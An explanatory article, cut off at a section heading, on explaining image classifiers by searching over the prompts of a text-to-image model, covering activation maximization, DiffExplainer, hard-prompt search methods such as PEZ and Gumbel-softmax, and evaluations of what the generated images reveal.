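# Explaining image classifiers by searching over the prompts of a text-to-image model

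## What does it mean to explain a classifier by searching over prompts?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bee", "padlock" or "dog sled". Training adjusts millions of weights until the correct class usually scores highest, but inspecting those weights doesn't show whether a high score for "dog sled" came from the sled, the huskies or the snow. Test accuracy doesn't show this either, because photographs of dog sleds tend to contain all three.

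Explaining a classifier by searching over prompts means using a text-to-image model, which turns a written prompt into a picture, to find the prompt whose pictures the classifier scores highest for a chosen class. Both networks stay fixed during the search. If the best prompt for "dog sled" yields pictures of huskies running through snow with no sled, then the classifier does not need a sled to assign that label.

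The underlying idea is older than text-to-image models, but most of the method comes from three papers whose teams work mainly at the University of Catania in Italy. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the numbers that encode a prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words, and *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rewrite whole sentences.

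### Units and the images that activate them

A classifier is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives and passes them on. A unit is a single output of a layer. A hidden unit is inside the network and has no assigned meaning, while a class unit is at the end and gives the score of one class. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, the penultimate layer (the last one before the class scores) has 2,048 hidden units, and each class score is a weighted sum of their outputs. A final operation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the probability of a class can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

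One way to learn what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep those with the strongest response. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) gave three reasons to go beyond this method. It needs images similar to the training data, and the researcher may not know what those data were. The most informative image may not exist in any collection. A photograph also shows many things at once, so if a unit responds to a lawn mower on grass, the researcher cannot tell from the photograph whether the grass contributed.

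Activation maximization builds the image instead. It searches for an input that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) restates the usual form, in which $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ the unit's response and the target is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

The search starts from a random image. Backpropagation computes how a small change to each pixel would change the response $f$. The search then changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the response, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial f/\partial x$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and repeats.

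When run on raw pixels, this procedure finds images that get very high responses from the classifier but mean nothing to a person. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) applied it to AlexNet, a classifier trained on the 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and got 99.99% confidence for images that were mostly unrecognizable. The paper also evolved images by mutating them and keeping those that scored best. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence over all 1,000 classes was 88%, about what the network gives to natural photographs, and the images were largely abstract patterns.

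Their leading explanation is that a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$, and so divides the space of possible images into regions, one per class. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of each region. Training does not constrain the rest, and an unrestricted search ends up there. A model that also estimated $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself, could discount such inputs. Retraining is at best a partial fix. When the team added fooling images to ImageNet as an extra class and retrained the network, its median confidence on newly bred images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of the same process did not help a network that reads handwritten digits.

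So the search has to stay among images that resemble photographs. Earlier researchers added hand-designed penalties, for instance against sharp pixel noise. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues instead put a trained image generator in front of the classifier. The generator turns a code $y$, a short list of numbers, into a realistic picture $G(y)$. With both networks fixed, the search adjusts the code to maximize $f(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert$, where the small weight $\lambda$ keeps the code from growing extreme. The gradient runs back through the classifier and the generator to the code.

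This means the picture's content may come from the image-producing network rather than the unit, a doubt that also applies to every later method. The 2016 team tested for this by training three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for one classifier, had their color channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. With the same image-producing network throughout, the pictures for units trained on altered photographs showed cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out detail, so the classifier's own training did affect the pictures. However, the test covers only that image-producing network, and image quality dropped for classifiers built very differently from the one used to train it.

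### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

Prompt search replaces that network with a frozen text-to-image model, the generator, which covers a far wider range of pictures and takes text as input. The generator is usually a latent diffusion model, the design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). "Latent" refers to a compressed version of the image. At a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions.

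1. The text encoder turns the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) into vectors that steer the rest of the process.
2. The program fills the compressed grid with random noise, $z$.
3. A denoising network estimates the noise in the grid and removes part of it. This step repeats, often 25 times or more, and each pass uses the prompt's vectors.
4. A decoder expands the clean grid into a full-size image.

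The developers trained the denoising network on real images to which they had added known amounts of noise. Its training error is the squared difference between the added noise and the noise it predicted.

Text enters the network through cross-attention. The network computes a query at each position of the grid, and a key and a value from each token's vector. The better a token's key matches a position's query, the more of that token's value is added to that position. *A-STAR* (2023) shows that, for a prompt mentioning a cat and a bird, the attention map for each animal's word covers where that animal appears in the picture.

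Some samplers add no further randomness after step 2 (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023, *DiG-IN*). With such a sampler, the image is a fixed function $G(t, z)$ of the prompt $t$ and the starting noise $z$. The same prompt with new noise gives a new image.

Text-to-image generators differ in design. *DEXTER* uses Stable Diffusion, which reads prompts with a text encoder called CLIP that accepts at most 77 tokens. According to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), newer models such as Flux replace the older denoising network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The search runs the whole chain again for every prompt it tries, so speed matters. *UNBOX* uses a version of Flux that needs a single denoising step, and Pennisi and colleagues chose a fast variant with fewer than ten steps.

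### The objective, and why it is an average

Write $f$ for the response of the chosen unit. Prompt search looks for

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(G(t,z))\big],$$

the prompt whose images activate the unit most strongly on average over random noise. The formula needs no separate penalty for unrealistic images, because the generator is supposed to supply the realism. For a class unit, Pennisi and colleagues minimize the average of $-\log p$ instead, where $p$ is the probability of the target class. That version punishes an occasional total miss more heavily.

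This invented example shows the effect of averaging. It uses the class "dog sled" and two prompts, each with the same four noise samples. Each entry is the probability that the classifier gives to "dog sled".

| Noise sample | "huskies in snow" | "a wooden bench" |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| $z_2$ | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| $z_3$ | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| $z_4$ | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.29 |

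Anyone who tried only $z_1$ would conclude that the classifier responds to benches. Perhaps that noise happened to produce a low bench with curved legs on a white floor, which looks much like a sled. The bench does worse on the other three samples, and the average probability over all four is twice as high for the huskies. The gap is wider for the average of $-\log p$ (lower is better), which is about 0.51 for the huskies and 2.21 for the bench. A third measure, the activation score, is the percentage of a prompt's images that the classifier assigns to the target class. If the bench is classified as "dog sled" only with $z_1$, its activation score is 25%, against 100% for the huskies.

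No search can average over all possible noise, so each one approximates the average. Pennisi and colleagues found that optimizing with one fixed $z$ produces a prompt fitted to that noise, which then cannot produce varied samples. They therefore draw new noise at every step, so the averaging happens during the search. The *UNBOX* search scores one image per prompt, which makes each comparison noisy. *DEXTER* generated 100 images per class for its final evaluation. For some classes all 100 images hit the target, but for others only 20 did, so a single image from one of those classes would miss about 80% of the time.

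### Three places to search

A prompt can vary as vectors, as tokens or as sentences, and the choice determines how much access to the classifier the search needs.

| What the search varies | What it returns in words | What it needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (vectors) | Nothing directly | Gradients, and so the weights |
| Vocabulary tokens | A few real words | Gradients in *DEXTER*; scores alone can suffice |
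| Sentences | A readable description | Output probabilities only |

A soft prompt consists of adjustable vectors that need not match any word. Gradients can move these vectors smoothly, which makes the search easier, but people can't read the result. A hard prompt consists of real vocabulary tokens. Each token has its own vector, so hard prompts are isolated points in the space of soft prompts, and the best soft prompt of a given length must score at least as high as the best hard prompt of that length. In practice, searches stop at local optima, so the soft prompt they find may score lower than the hard one.

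With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about six billion billion possible hard prompts of four tokens. Gradients help in searching them but are not strictly necessary. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a search without gradients. The method proposed vectors for four tokens, replaced each with the nearest real token, generated images from the prompt and scored them with a classifier, trying up to 5,000 prompts for a target. The aim was to attack the generator, not to explain the classifier, but the results also show a risk for explanation, because a prompt made of real tokens can still be gibberish. For example, the tokens "turbo lhaff√", placed before "a picture of a mountain", made Stable Diffusion draw dogs.

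Sentences written by a language model avoid that problem, since the model tends to write fluent text. They are also hard prompts, but chosen differently. A search that uses only output probabilities works on a classifier that a company offers as a paid online service, but it is limited to class units because such a service does not expose the hidden ones.

### What comes out

The search returns a prompt, from which the generator can produce an unlimited supply of images. Pennisi and colleagues call the distribution of these images the explanation distribution. A readable prompt serves as a hypothesis about what the unit responds to. It is only a hypothesis because a high average activation shows that such images are enough to activate the unit, but not what the classifier relies on in ordinary photographs. One prompt may also capture only one of several cues. In the example from *UNBOX*,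 huskies, snow, a sled or people in winter clothing may each activate the class "dog sled", so the method keeps a list of high-scoring terms.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a good explanation distribution. Its images should activate the unit to a required average level, and it should otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution $p(x)$ of natural images. The unique solution is $q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}$, which weights each natural image more heavily the more strongly the unit responds to it. Here $f(x)$ is the unit's response, and the required average level determines $\beta$. Prompt search can match this distribution only as well as some prompt can describe it. Zhou and colleagues call the prompt an information bottleneck, and their own method does not use prompts.

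### Core and spurious features

To check such hypotheses, researchers need units whose meaning people have already judged, and *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) supplied them. It defines a core feature as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that is likely to occur with the object but isn't part of it, such as fingers with "band aid" or snow with a dog sled.

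They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because the penultimate units of such networks often match things a person can name. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they ranked the units by average contribution to the class score, which is the unit's mean response on images assigned to the class multiplied by the weight connecting it to the class. For each of the top five units per class, paid online workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the response. Five workers judged whether the highlighted thing belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 units counted as spurious, spread over 93 classes.

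These labels describe the units of one unusually robust network, and each applies only to a particular class, since the same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. Singla and Feizi also warn that the procedure may miss cues that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender. Still, the labels are relevant to how other classifiers behave. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the spurious regions of "drake" images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% when they added noise to the core regions. For "dog sled", all five labeled units are spurious.

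## What does gradient descent on the text embedding find?

DiffExplainer runs gradient descent on a soft prompt, which in its smallest form is $t = [\text{start}, t_1, \text{end}]$. The text encoder requires the start and end markers, which stay fixed. The search changes only $t_1$, a vector that takes the place of a word's vector. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator that the same group later used for *DEXTER*, such a vector has 768 numbers.

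### One step of the search

Each step runs the whole chain forward to make an image and then backward to improve the prompt.

1. The program draws new random noise $z$.
2. The generator makes an image $x$ from $z$ and the prompt, which reaches the denoising network as the text encoder's vectors $e$.
3. The classifier scores $x$, and the program computes a loss $L$, which is lower the better the image suits the target.
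4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of $L$ back through the classifier, the decoder, every denoising pass and the text encoder. The program then moves $t_1$ slightly in the direction that lowers $L$.

By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the vector is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial e}\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial t_1}.$$

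The first factor gives the pixel changes that would lower the loss. Searches over raw pixels used this factor alone and produced unrecognizable images. The second factor keeps a pixel change only to the extent that some change in the steering vectors can produce it. This mostly removes scattered changes to single pixels but keeps changes such as more snow or a darker background.

The second factor is also the one that takes the most compute. An ordinary diffusion sampler may need hundreds of denoising passes, and backpropagation has to go through all of them. Pennisi and colleagues therefore use latent consistency models. A diffusion sampler follows a path from noise to image in many small steps. A latent consistency model is trained to predict the end of that path from any point along it, so it can take a few large jumps instead and needs fewer than ten passes. In the group's later work,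 *DEXTER*, Carnemolla and colleagues used four passes per image and needed about ten minutes per class on H100 processors.

Drawing new noise at every step, the guard against a prompt that fits only one noise sample, also has a simple mathematical justification. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_t\,\mathbb{E}_z[L(t,z)] = \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_t L(t,z)].$$

Each step therefore gives a rough but unbiased estimate of the direction that improves the prompt on average over all noise samples. A search that kept one noise sample could settle on something like the invented wooden bench, but with new noise at each step, most steps would move the prompt away from it.

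### From a class to a unit within a class

For a target class $c$, the loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_c$. Written with the raw class scores $s_k$ that enter the softmax, it is

$$-\log p_c = -s_c + \log \sum_k e^{s_k}.$$

Lowering this loss raises the target's score with weight $1-p_c$ and lowers every other class's score with weight $p_k$. Suppose the classifier gives the current images probability 0.5 for "dog sled" and 0.3 for "Siberian husky", which is also an ImageNet class. The next step raises the sled score with weight 0.5 and lowers the husky score with weight 0.3. So the search favors images that separate the class from its closest rivals, which need not be typical images of the class. Both weights shrink toward zero as $p_c$ approaches one.

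For a hidden unit, the search directly maximizes the unit's average response. This objective has no competing terms and no upper limit, so the gradient does not shrink in the same way.

Pennisi and colleagues use a third objective when they want to know what a particular unit contributes to a particular class. They take the five most important penultimate units for the class, ranked as Singla and Feizi ranked them, and for each unit $u$ with response $f_u$ they look for

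$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log p_c(G(t,z)) - f_u(G(t,z))\big].$$

They add the class term because a unit so close to the output usually feeds several classes. The images that activate it most may belong to a different class, in which case we learn little from them about "dog sled". This invented example shows the effect for one unit.

| Images from the prompt | Unit's response | Probability of "dog sled" | $-\log p$ | Combined loss |
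|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves in a forest | 4.0 | 0.02 | 3.91 | −0.09 |
| Huskies in snow | 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −2.39 |

The wolves produce a higher response from the unit, but the huskies have a lower combined loss. The formula has no weight to balance the two terms. If the wolves brought the unit's response to 9.0, their combined loss would be −5.09, lower than the huskies', even with a class probability of 2%. The class term therefore matters less for units whose responses tend to be high.

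The class term also helps Pennisi and colleagues sort units into core and spurious without human judges. They generate ten images per unit, use a pair of segmentation models to find and outline the object named by the class, and measure what share of the image it fills. A unit counts as core if the average share reaches a threshold, and as spurious otherwise. This test only makes sense if the object had a chance to appear, and the class term provides that chance.

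According to Pennisi and colleagues, the class term does not force the object into the picture, because a spurious feature is by definition enough for the classifier to predict the class. *Salient ImageNet* uses a weaker definition, in which a spurious feature only has to be likely to occur with the object. Snow may raise the "dog sled" score without being enough for the classifier to predict that class. For a unit that detects snow, the class term could then bring a sled into the picture, and the procedure would label the unit as core.

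Zhou and colleagues object to the class term on more general grounds. They prove that if the search requires a higher class score than the unit's preferred images would reach, the resulting images must differ from those preferred images. They illustrate this with their own generator, which steers the image directly. Across four images, one feature's response stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while they raised a separate score, for how well the image matched a fixed text, from 4 to 41. The content of the images changed completely. Because the added score measured a match with text instead of a class probability, the example does not show how far DiffExplainer's images drift. But it does illustrate that optimizing the hidden-unit objective shows what the unit responds to, while optimizing the combined objective shows what it responds to in images that the classifier assigns to the class.

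### Narrowing the question with a prefix

The adjustable vector can also follow ordinary words. Pennisi and colleagues put "A texture of" or "A shape of" in front of it and keep the vectors of those words fixed. The search then looks for the texture, or the shape, that most raises the class score. In their examples, the two prefixes produce quite different pictures for the same class. It would be harder to steer a search over pixels in this way.

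If the prompt has a prefix that asks for a texture, the search will return the best texture it can find, even for a class that the classifier recognizes almost entirely by shape. Learning whether texture or shape matters more would require comparing the activation scores of a texture prompt and a shape prompt. The loss also doesn't check that the picture is still a texture. The adjustable vector can take values that no word has, so it may overpower the prefix.

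### What the images showed

The main findings are images in which the named object is missing or incomplete.

| Class | Classifier | What the generated images showed |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock | Robust ResNet-50 | A pattern of wood, no padlock |
| Dog sled | CaffeNet | Dogs, snow and trees |
| Bee | CaffeNet | Flowers |
| Flagpole | CaffeNet | The US flag |
| Ostrich | CaffeNet | Ostrich legs |

The robust ResNet-50 is the network used to produce the *Salient ImageNet* labels, and CaffeNet is a close variant of AlexNet. For other classes, the images did show the object, and Pennisi and colleagues count those classes as unbiased.

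The result for "bee" is the most instructive because the word "bee" has its own vector, so it lies inside the space DiffExplainer searched. If pictures of bees scored higher on average than pictures of flowers, a perfect search would have ended at bees. So either CaffeNet gives flowers the higher score for "bee", or the search stopped too early.

The first explanation has some support. A variant of the search that picks a real word returned "a picture of flower cluster" for the same class on a different classifier, the robust ResNet-50. But the second explanation is also possible, and Pennisi and colleagues name it as a limitation. Their results depend on the starting seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices, and some runs get stuck in a local minimum and produce unclear images. A single run that ends in flowers is therefore weak evidence, and several runs from different seeds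 would be much better evidence if they all ended there. Pennisi and colleagues also warn that the generator may produce sexual or otherwise unsuitable images during a search.

A later measurement suggests that the images, or at least descriptions of them, often miss what the classifier responds to most. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla and colleagues used captions of DiffExplainer's images as prompts for 30 classes. The average activation score on the robust ResNet-50 was about 40%, compared with 65% for the prompt "a picture of a" followed by the class name. The gap was smaller for the 15 classes whose top five units all count as spurious (33% against 43%) than for the 15 whose top five units all count as core (48% against 86%). A caption loses much of what is in an image, so the original vectors may well have scored higher than 40%, but putting the finding into words still requires a caption or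 something like it.

### Does text reach further than a GAN?

Pennisi and colleagues compared their images for CaffeNet with those of three older methods. Two adjust pixels under hand-designed penalties, and the third is the 2016 method of Nguyen and colleagues. Pennisi and colleagues call the image-producing network in that method a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real photographs.

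The comparison is qualitative, with side-by-side pictures in which DiffExplainer's are visibly sharper and more photographic. *DEXTER* later measured image quality with CLIP-IQA, which scores whether an image is closer to the phrase "Good photo" or to "Bad photo". Carnemolla and colleagues report 0.89 for DiffExplainer, 0.74 for the 2016 method, and 0.37 and 0.82 for the two pixel methods. These scores measure how good the pictures look and don't involve the classifier under study, so they cannot show which method explains it better.

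For "ostrich", the 2016 method produced whole ostriches where DiffExplainer produced legs, and for "bee" it still produced bees. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the 2016 method's GAN can only generate images like those it learned from, so it fills in the whole object and hides the classifier's bias. They say a text embedding gives access to a much wider range of images, including some that activate a class without showing its object.

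A text-to-image model covers more kinds of picture than a network trained on ImageNet alone, but the older network can do more than reproduce its training images. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on classifiers trained with altered photographs, it produced cut-up objects and wrong colors, which its training images did not contain. A text-to-image model is also biased by its training data. Given an input near "flower", it will draw the kind of flower picture that people tend to caption.

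The leg and flower images also do not show which method is right about CaffeNet. An ostrich's legs may be enough for a high score, but the whole bird may score just as high or higher. Averaging the class probability over many images from each method would show which method's images score higher. Covering the legs in real ostrich photographs would show whether CaffeNet relies on them.

### What the students saw

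Pennisi and colleagues recruited 100 master's and doctoral students in computer science to evaluate the images. The students saw real photographs with the region where a unit of the robust ResNet-50 responded highlighted. They then rated how strongly an explanation image resembled that region, from 1 (no resemblance) to 5 (strong resemblance). Some explanation images came from DiffExplainer and the rest from feature attack, which alters the pixels of a real image to strengthen the unit's response.

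DiffExplainer averaged 3.08 on a five-point scale and feature attack 2.40, a highly significant difference ($t = 10.32$, $p \ll 0.01$) of about two thirds of a point. DiffExplainer's average is close to the middle of the scale. Students found DiffExplainer's images more recognizable than distorted photographs, but not a close match for the highlighted regions.

In the same paper, Pennisi and colleagues criticize heatmaps because a highlighted region often contains several visual attributes at once, and they suggest that this misled the people who labeled *Salient ImageNet*. But they also use highlighted regions as the standard that the generated images have to match. If the regions are ambiguous, a close match doesn't show which attribute the image and the region share.

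The same students also looked at images for each class and for each of its top five units, and noted what each contained: the whole object, a part, a shape, a texture or the context. For most of the classes that *Salient ImageNet* marks as biased, the unit images mainly contained context. For the unbiased classes, the most common answer was the whole object, but the students also noted texture and context. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that context and texture can be useful alongside the object and that *Salient ImageNet* labels them spurious too readily. The disagreement is partly about definition, since a feature can help a classifier on most photographs and still cause errors on unusual ones.

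### An outside test, and what replaced the method

Pennisi and colleagues released DiffExplainer as a preprint in April 2024 and published a journal version in *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in 2025. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues, who work at other institutions, tested it on hidden features of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's output as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are usually easier to name than single units.

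Zhou and colleagues gave DiffExplainer five adjustable vectors and ran it on 100 randomly chosen features. They tuned every method to reach a similar level of activation, and the averages were 15.34 for DiffExplainer, 16.51 for MACO, a recent form of activation maximization without prompts, and 16.20 for their own method. Four people then rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made them. DiffExplainer averaged 1.95, MACO 1.92 and the new method 2.92. Four raters are few, and Zhou and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. But the nearly equal scores of DiffExplainer and MACO don't depend on the new method, and they show no gain in clarity from DiffExplainer's text-to-image model over a search without one.

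They attribute the result to the prompt's information bottleneck, since many hidden features respond to fine visual patterns that words describe poorly. If so, prompts should work better for classes, which have names, than for hidden features. The test did not include classes, so the Catania group's own work is still the only support for DiffExplainer's results for "bee" and "padlock".

That group had similar trouble with hidden units. Carnemolla and colleagues found that DiffExplainer's images reproduced shapes, colors and textures well but often turned into abstract patterns. They asked 100 paid online workers to compare images from DiffExplainer and *DEXTER* with highlighted regions and say what kind of similarity they saw. The workers chose shape, color or texture more often for DiffExplainer, and meaning or context more often for *DEXTER*. They also answered "none" less often for *DEXTER*.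 The overall difference was statistically significant, but not strongly so ($\chi^2 = 15.36$, $p = 0.032$).

Their other complaint was that nobody can read a vector. In 2025 the group replaced DiffExplainer with *DEXTER*, which searches over real words. When Carnemolla and colleagues tested *UNBOX* in 2026, they used *DEXTER* as the earlier method for comparison and left out DiffExplainer.

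## How can the search be made to return real words?

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to look up the vocabulary word whose vector is closest to each adjustable vector, but this can go wrong. As an invented example, suppose a word's vector were a single number, with "bee" at 1 and "flower" at 3, and a search for the class "bee" ended at 1.9. The lookup would return "bee", even though 1.9 is almost as close to "flower".

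| Value | Nearest word | Probability of the class "bee" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bee | 0.2 |
| 1.9 | bee | 0.9 |
| 3 | flower | 0.6 |

Rounding the soft prompt at 1.9 to the nearest word, "bee", would mislead a reader into thinking that the classifier looks for bees. The word "bee" scores only 0.2, while "flower" scores 0.6. The soft prompt scores well because of its exact position between the words, which rounding loses.

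### Soft prompts that read as something else

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the words nearest to a trained soft prompt can be almost any text. They trained soft prompts that made GPT-2, a language model, sort texts into categories such as news topics. They added to the usual loss a small penalty on the distance between the soft prompt and the vectors of a text chosen in advance. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for unrelated tasks and random sentences, one of them a line of computer code.

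On five tasks, the trained prompts mostly rounded to the chosen text with a word overlap of 94% or more, and their accuracy was at most about 2% lower than that of prompts trained without the penalty. One prompt that sorted news stories with 89% accuracy rounded word for word to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Prompts that rounded to a true description of their task did no better than prompts that rounded to irrelevant text.

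Every word has a region around it containing the infinitely many vectors that are closer to it than to any other word. A deep network can respond very differently to two vectors from the same region, so the region for one word can contain good prompts for many tasks.

These were text tasks, and Khashabi and colleagues deliberately created the mismatch. They found this hard to do with prompts of only four tokens, where the overlap stayed below 60%. DiffExplainer's smallest prompt has one adjustable vector and feeds an image generator, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The result still means that the nearest word needs a separate test before anyone treats it as an explanation.

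### Rounding during the search

The alternative is to round during the search, so that every score belongs to real tokens. The simplest version rounds after every gradient step, but it easily gets stuck. For example, if two words lie at 0 and 1 and each step moves the vector by 0.2, a search that starts at 0 never reaches the second word, because rounding returns the vector to 0 every time.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this with an algorithm called PEZ, which keeps an unrounded copy $P$ of the prompt. Each step rounds the copy to real tokens, $P' = \text{Proj}(P)$, computes the gradient of the loss $L$ at the rounded prompt, and applies it to the copy:

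$$P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla_{P'} L,$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. In the example, the copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, which rounds to the second word. Later work, such as *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), compares PEZ with newer methods, and *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

In their image experiments, Wen and colleagues looked for eight tokens that described a given picture, rather than tokens that explained a classifier. They searched with CLIP, which has an image encoder as well as the text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. They then gave the tokens to Stable Diffusion and measured how similar the new pictures were to the original. On pictures from the web, PEZ's tokens reached a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.41 for a soft prompt of the same length. The soft prompt was fitted so closely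 to CLIP's comparison of text and image that it worked less well in Stable Diffusion, even though both models use the same text encoder.

The tokens were a mixture of real words and gibberish. For a picture of a campsite under the stars, they included "milkyway" and "campfire". A prompt that captured the style of some paintings contained "stargazing illustration tutorials sma internationalwomensday". Rounding guarantees that every token comes from the vocabulary, but together the tokens may not form a phrase that anyone would write.

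### Tokens that work without meaning much

The four-token search by Maus and colleagues has the same problem when a classifier scores the pictures. They searched for prompts that make Stable Diffusion produce pictures that ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, assigns to a chosen class. Each prompt's loss was $-\log p$, averaged over five pictures, where $p$ is the probability ResNet-18 gives that class. The search used no gradients, so it had to explore $4 \times 768 = 3{,}072$ numbers by trial and error. The better of its two optimizers, TuRBO, fits a statistical model of the loss inside a box around the best prompt so far. It enlarges the box after a run of successes and shrinks it after a run of failures.

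For 400 ImageNet classes with one-token names, TuRBO found a prompt that put most of the five pictures in the target class only 18.5% of the time. For 36.8% of the classes, it found a prompt with a lower loss than both the class name alone and "a picture of a" followed by the name. Each run took 30 to 60 minutes on an A100 processor.

Maus and colleagues then banned words related to the target. For each class, they tested the roughly 50,000 tokens one by one and removed every token that gave the class a log probability above −3 (a probability of about 5%). For "lizard", the search returned "louisiana argon hilton deta". For "aircraft", it put "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" in front of "a picture of the ocean". The ban had already removed any token that could produce the target class alone, so the more informative result is that these combinations produced it.

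These prompts worked because the loss depends only on the pictures. The text encoder processes all four tokens together, and any string whose vectors make the generator draw lizards scores as well as the word "lizard" would. Some tokens have an understandable link to the target, as "wwii" does to aircraft, but "hilton" has no obvious link to lizards. Someone who read the four words without the pictures might conclude that ResNet-18 associates lizards with hotels, when the pictures may show only lizards. Such a prompt shows how the generator responds to odd strings but reveals very little about the classifier.

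### Choosing a word with gradients

A search that returns real words and still uses gradients needs a way around the fact that choosing a word is a jump. Suppose it keeps a probability $\pi_i$ for each word $i$ and draws one word to make a picture. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn word the same, so the picture does not change and backpropagation has nothing to pass back. The average loss over all draws does change smoothly, with gradient

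$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i L_i\,\nabla \pi_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss when the search draws word $i$. Computing it exactly would require a picture for every word in the vocabulary at every step, which means 49,408 pictures with CLIP's vocabulary.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) gave an approximation that takes less computation. It starts from an older trick for drawing a word, which is to draw a random number $u_i$ evenly between 0 and 1 for each word, compute $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and pick the word with the largest total $a_i = \log \pi_i + g_i$.

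This picks word $i$ with probability exactly $\pi_i$. The noise $g_i$ follows the Gumbel distribution, which stays below $x$ with probability $e^{-e^{-x}}$, so $a_i$ stays below $x$ with probability $e^{-\pi_i e^{-x}}$. Word $i$ wins if its total is some value $x$ and every other total is lower. Adding up over all $x$ gives

$$\int \pi_i e^{-x} e^{-\pi_i e^{-x}} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-\pi_j e^{-x}}\,dx = \pi_i \int e^{-x} e^{-e^{-x}}\,dx = \pi_i.$$

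The exponents combine because the probabilities add up to one, and the last integral equals one because its integrand is the density of the Gumbel distribution.

All the randomness now sits in $g$, and the only remaining jump is picking the largest total. Jang and colleagues replace that step with a softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result comes to a clear choice. This invented draw uses three words.

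| Word | $\pi$ | $g$ | Total $a$ | $y$ at $\tau = 1$ | $y$ at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.59 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| bee | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.997 |
| snow | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.91 | 0.09 | 0.000 |

This draw picks "bee", although "flower" is more likely overall. Feeding the generator a blend of 59% "bee", 33% "flower" and 9% "snow" would bring back the soft prompt, because it mixes word vectors. The "straight-through" version instead makes the picture from "bee" alone and uses the gradient of the blend $y$ only in the backward pass. The generator therefore always receives a real word, and the gradient still indicates which way to shift the probabilities.

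The gradient is only approximate because it describes a small move away from "bee", but the search can only jump to other words. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) restates a result for a closely related method that uses an ordinary softmax in the backward pass. On average, that method estimates the loss of every other word by extending a straight line from the loss of the current one. The estimate can be poor when the words are far apart, as "bee" and "snow" probably are for an image generator.

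Lowering the temperature reduces this bias but makes the gradient vary more from draw to draw. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the same technique independently, found that this schedule made little difference.

Pennisi and colleagues used this technique in the variant of DiffExplainer that returned "a picture of flower cluster" for the class "bee" on the robust ResNet-50. The search adjusts one number for each word in the text encoder's vocabulary. Gumbel-softmax uses these numbers to choose one word, whose vector goes into the prompt. They optimized a single token for simplicity and showed only this example. Nothing in the variant favors words that fit the sentence, so it could return the kind of tokens that Maus and colleagues found.

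### How DEXTER fills in the blanks

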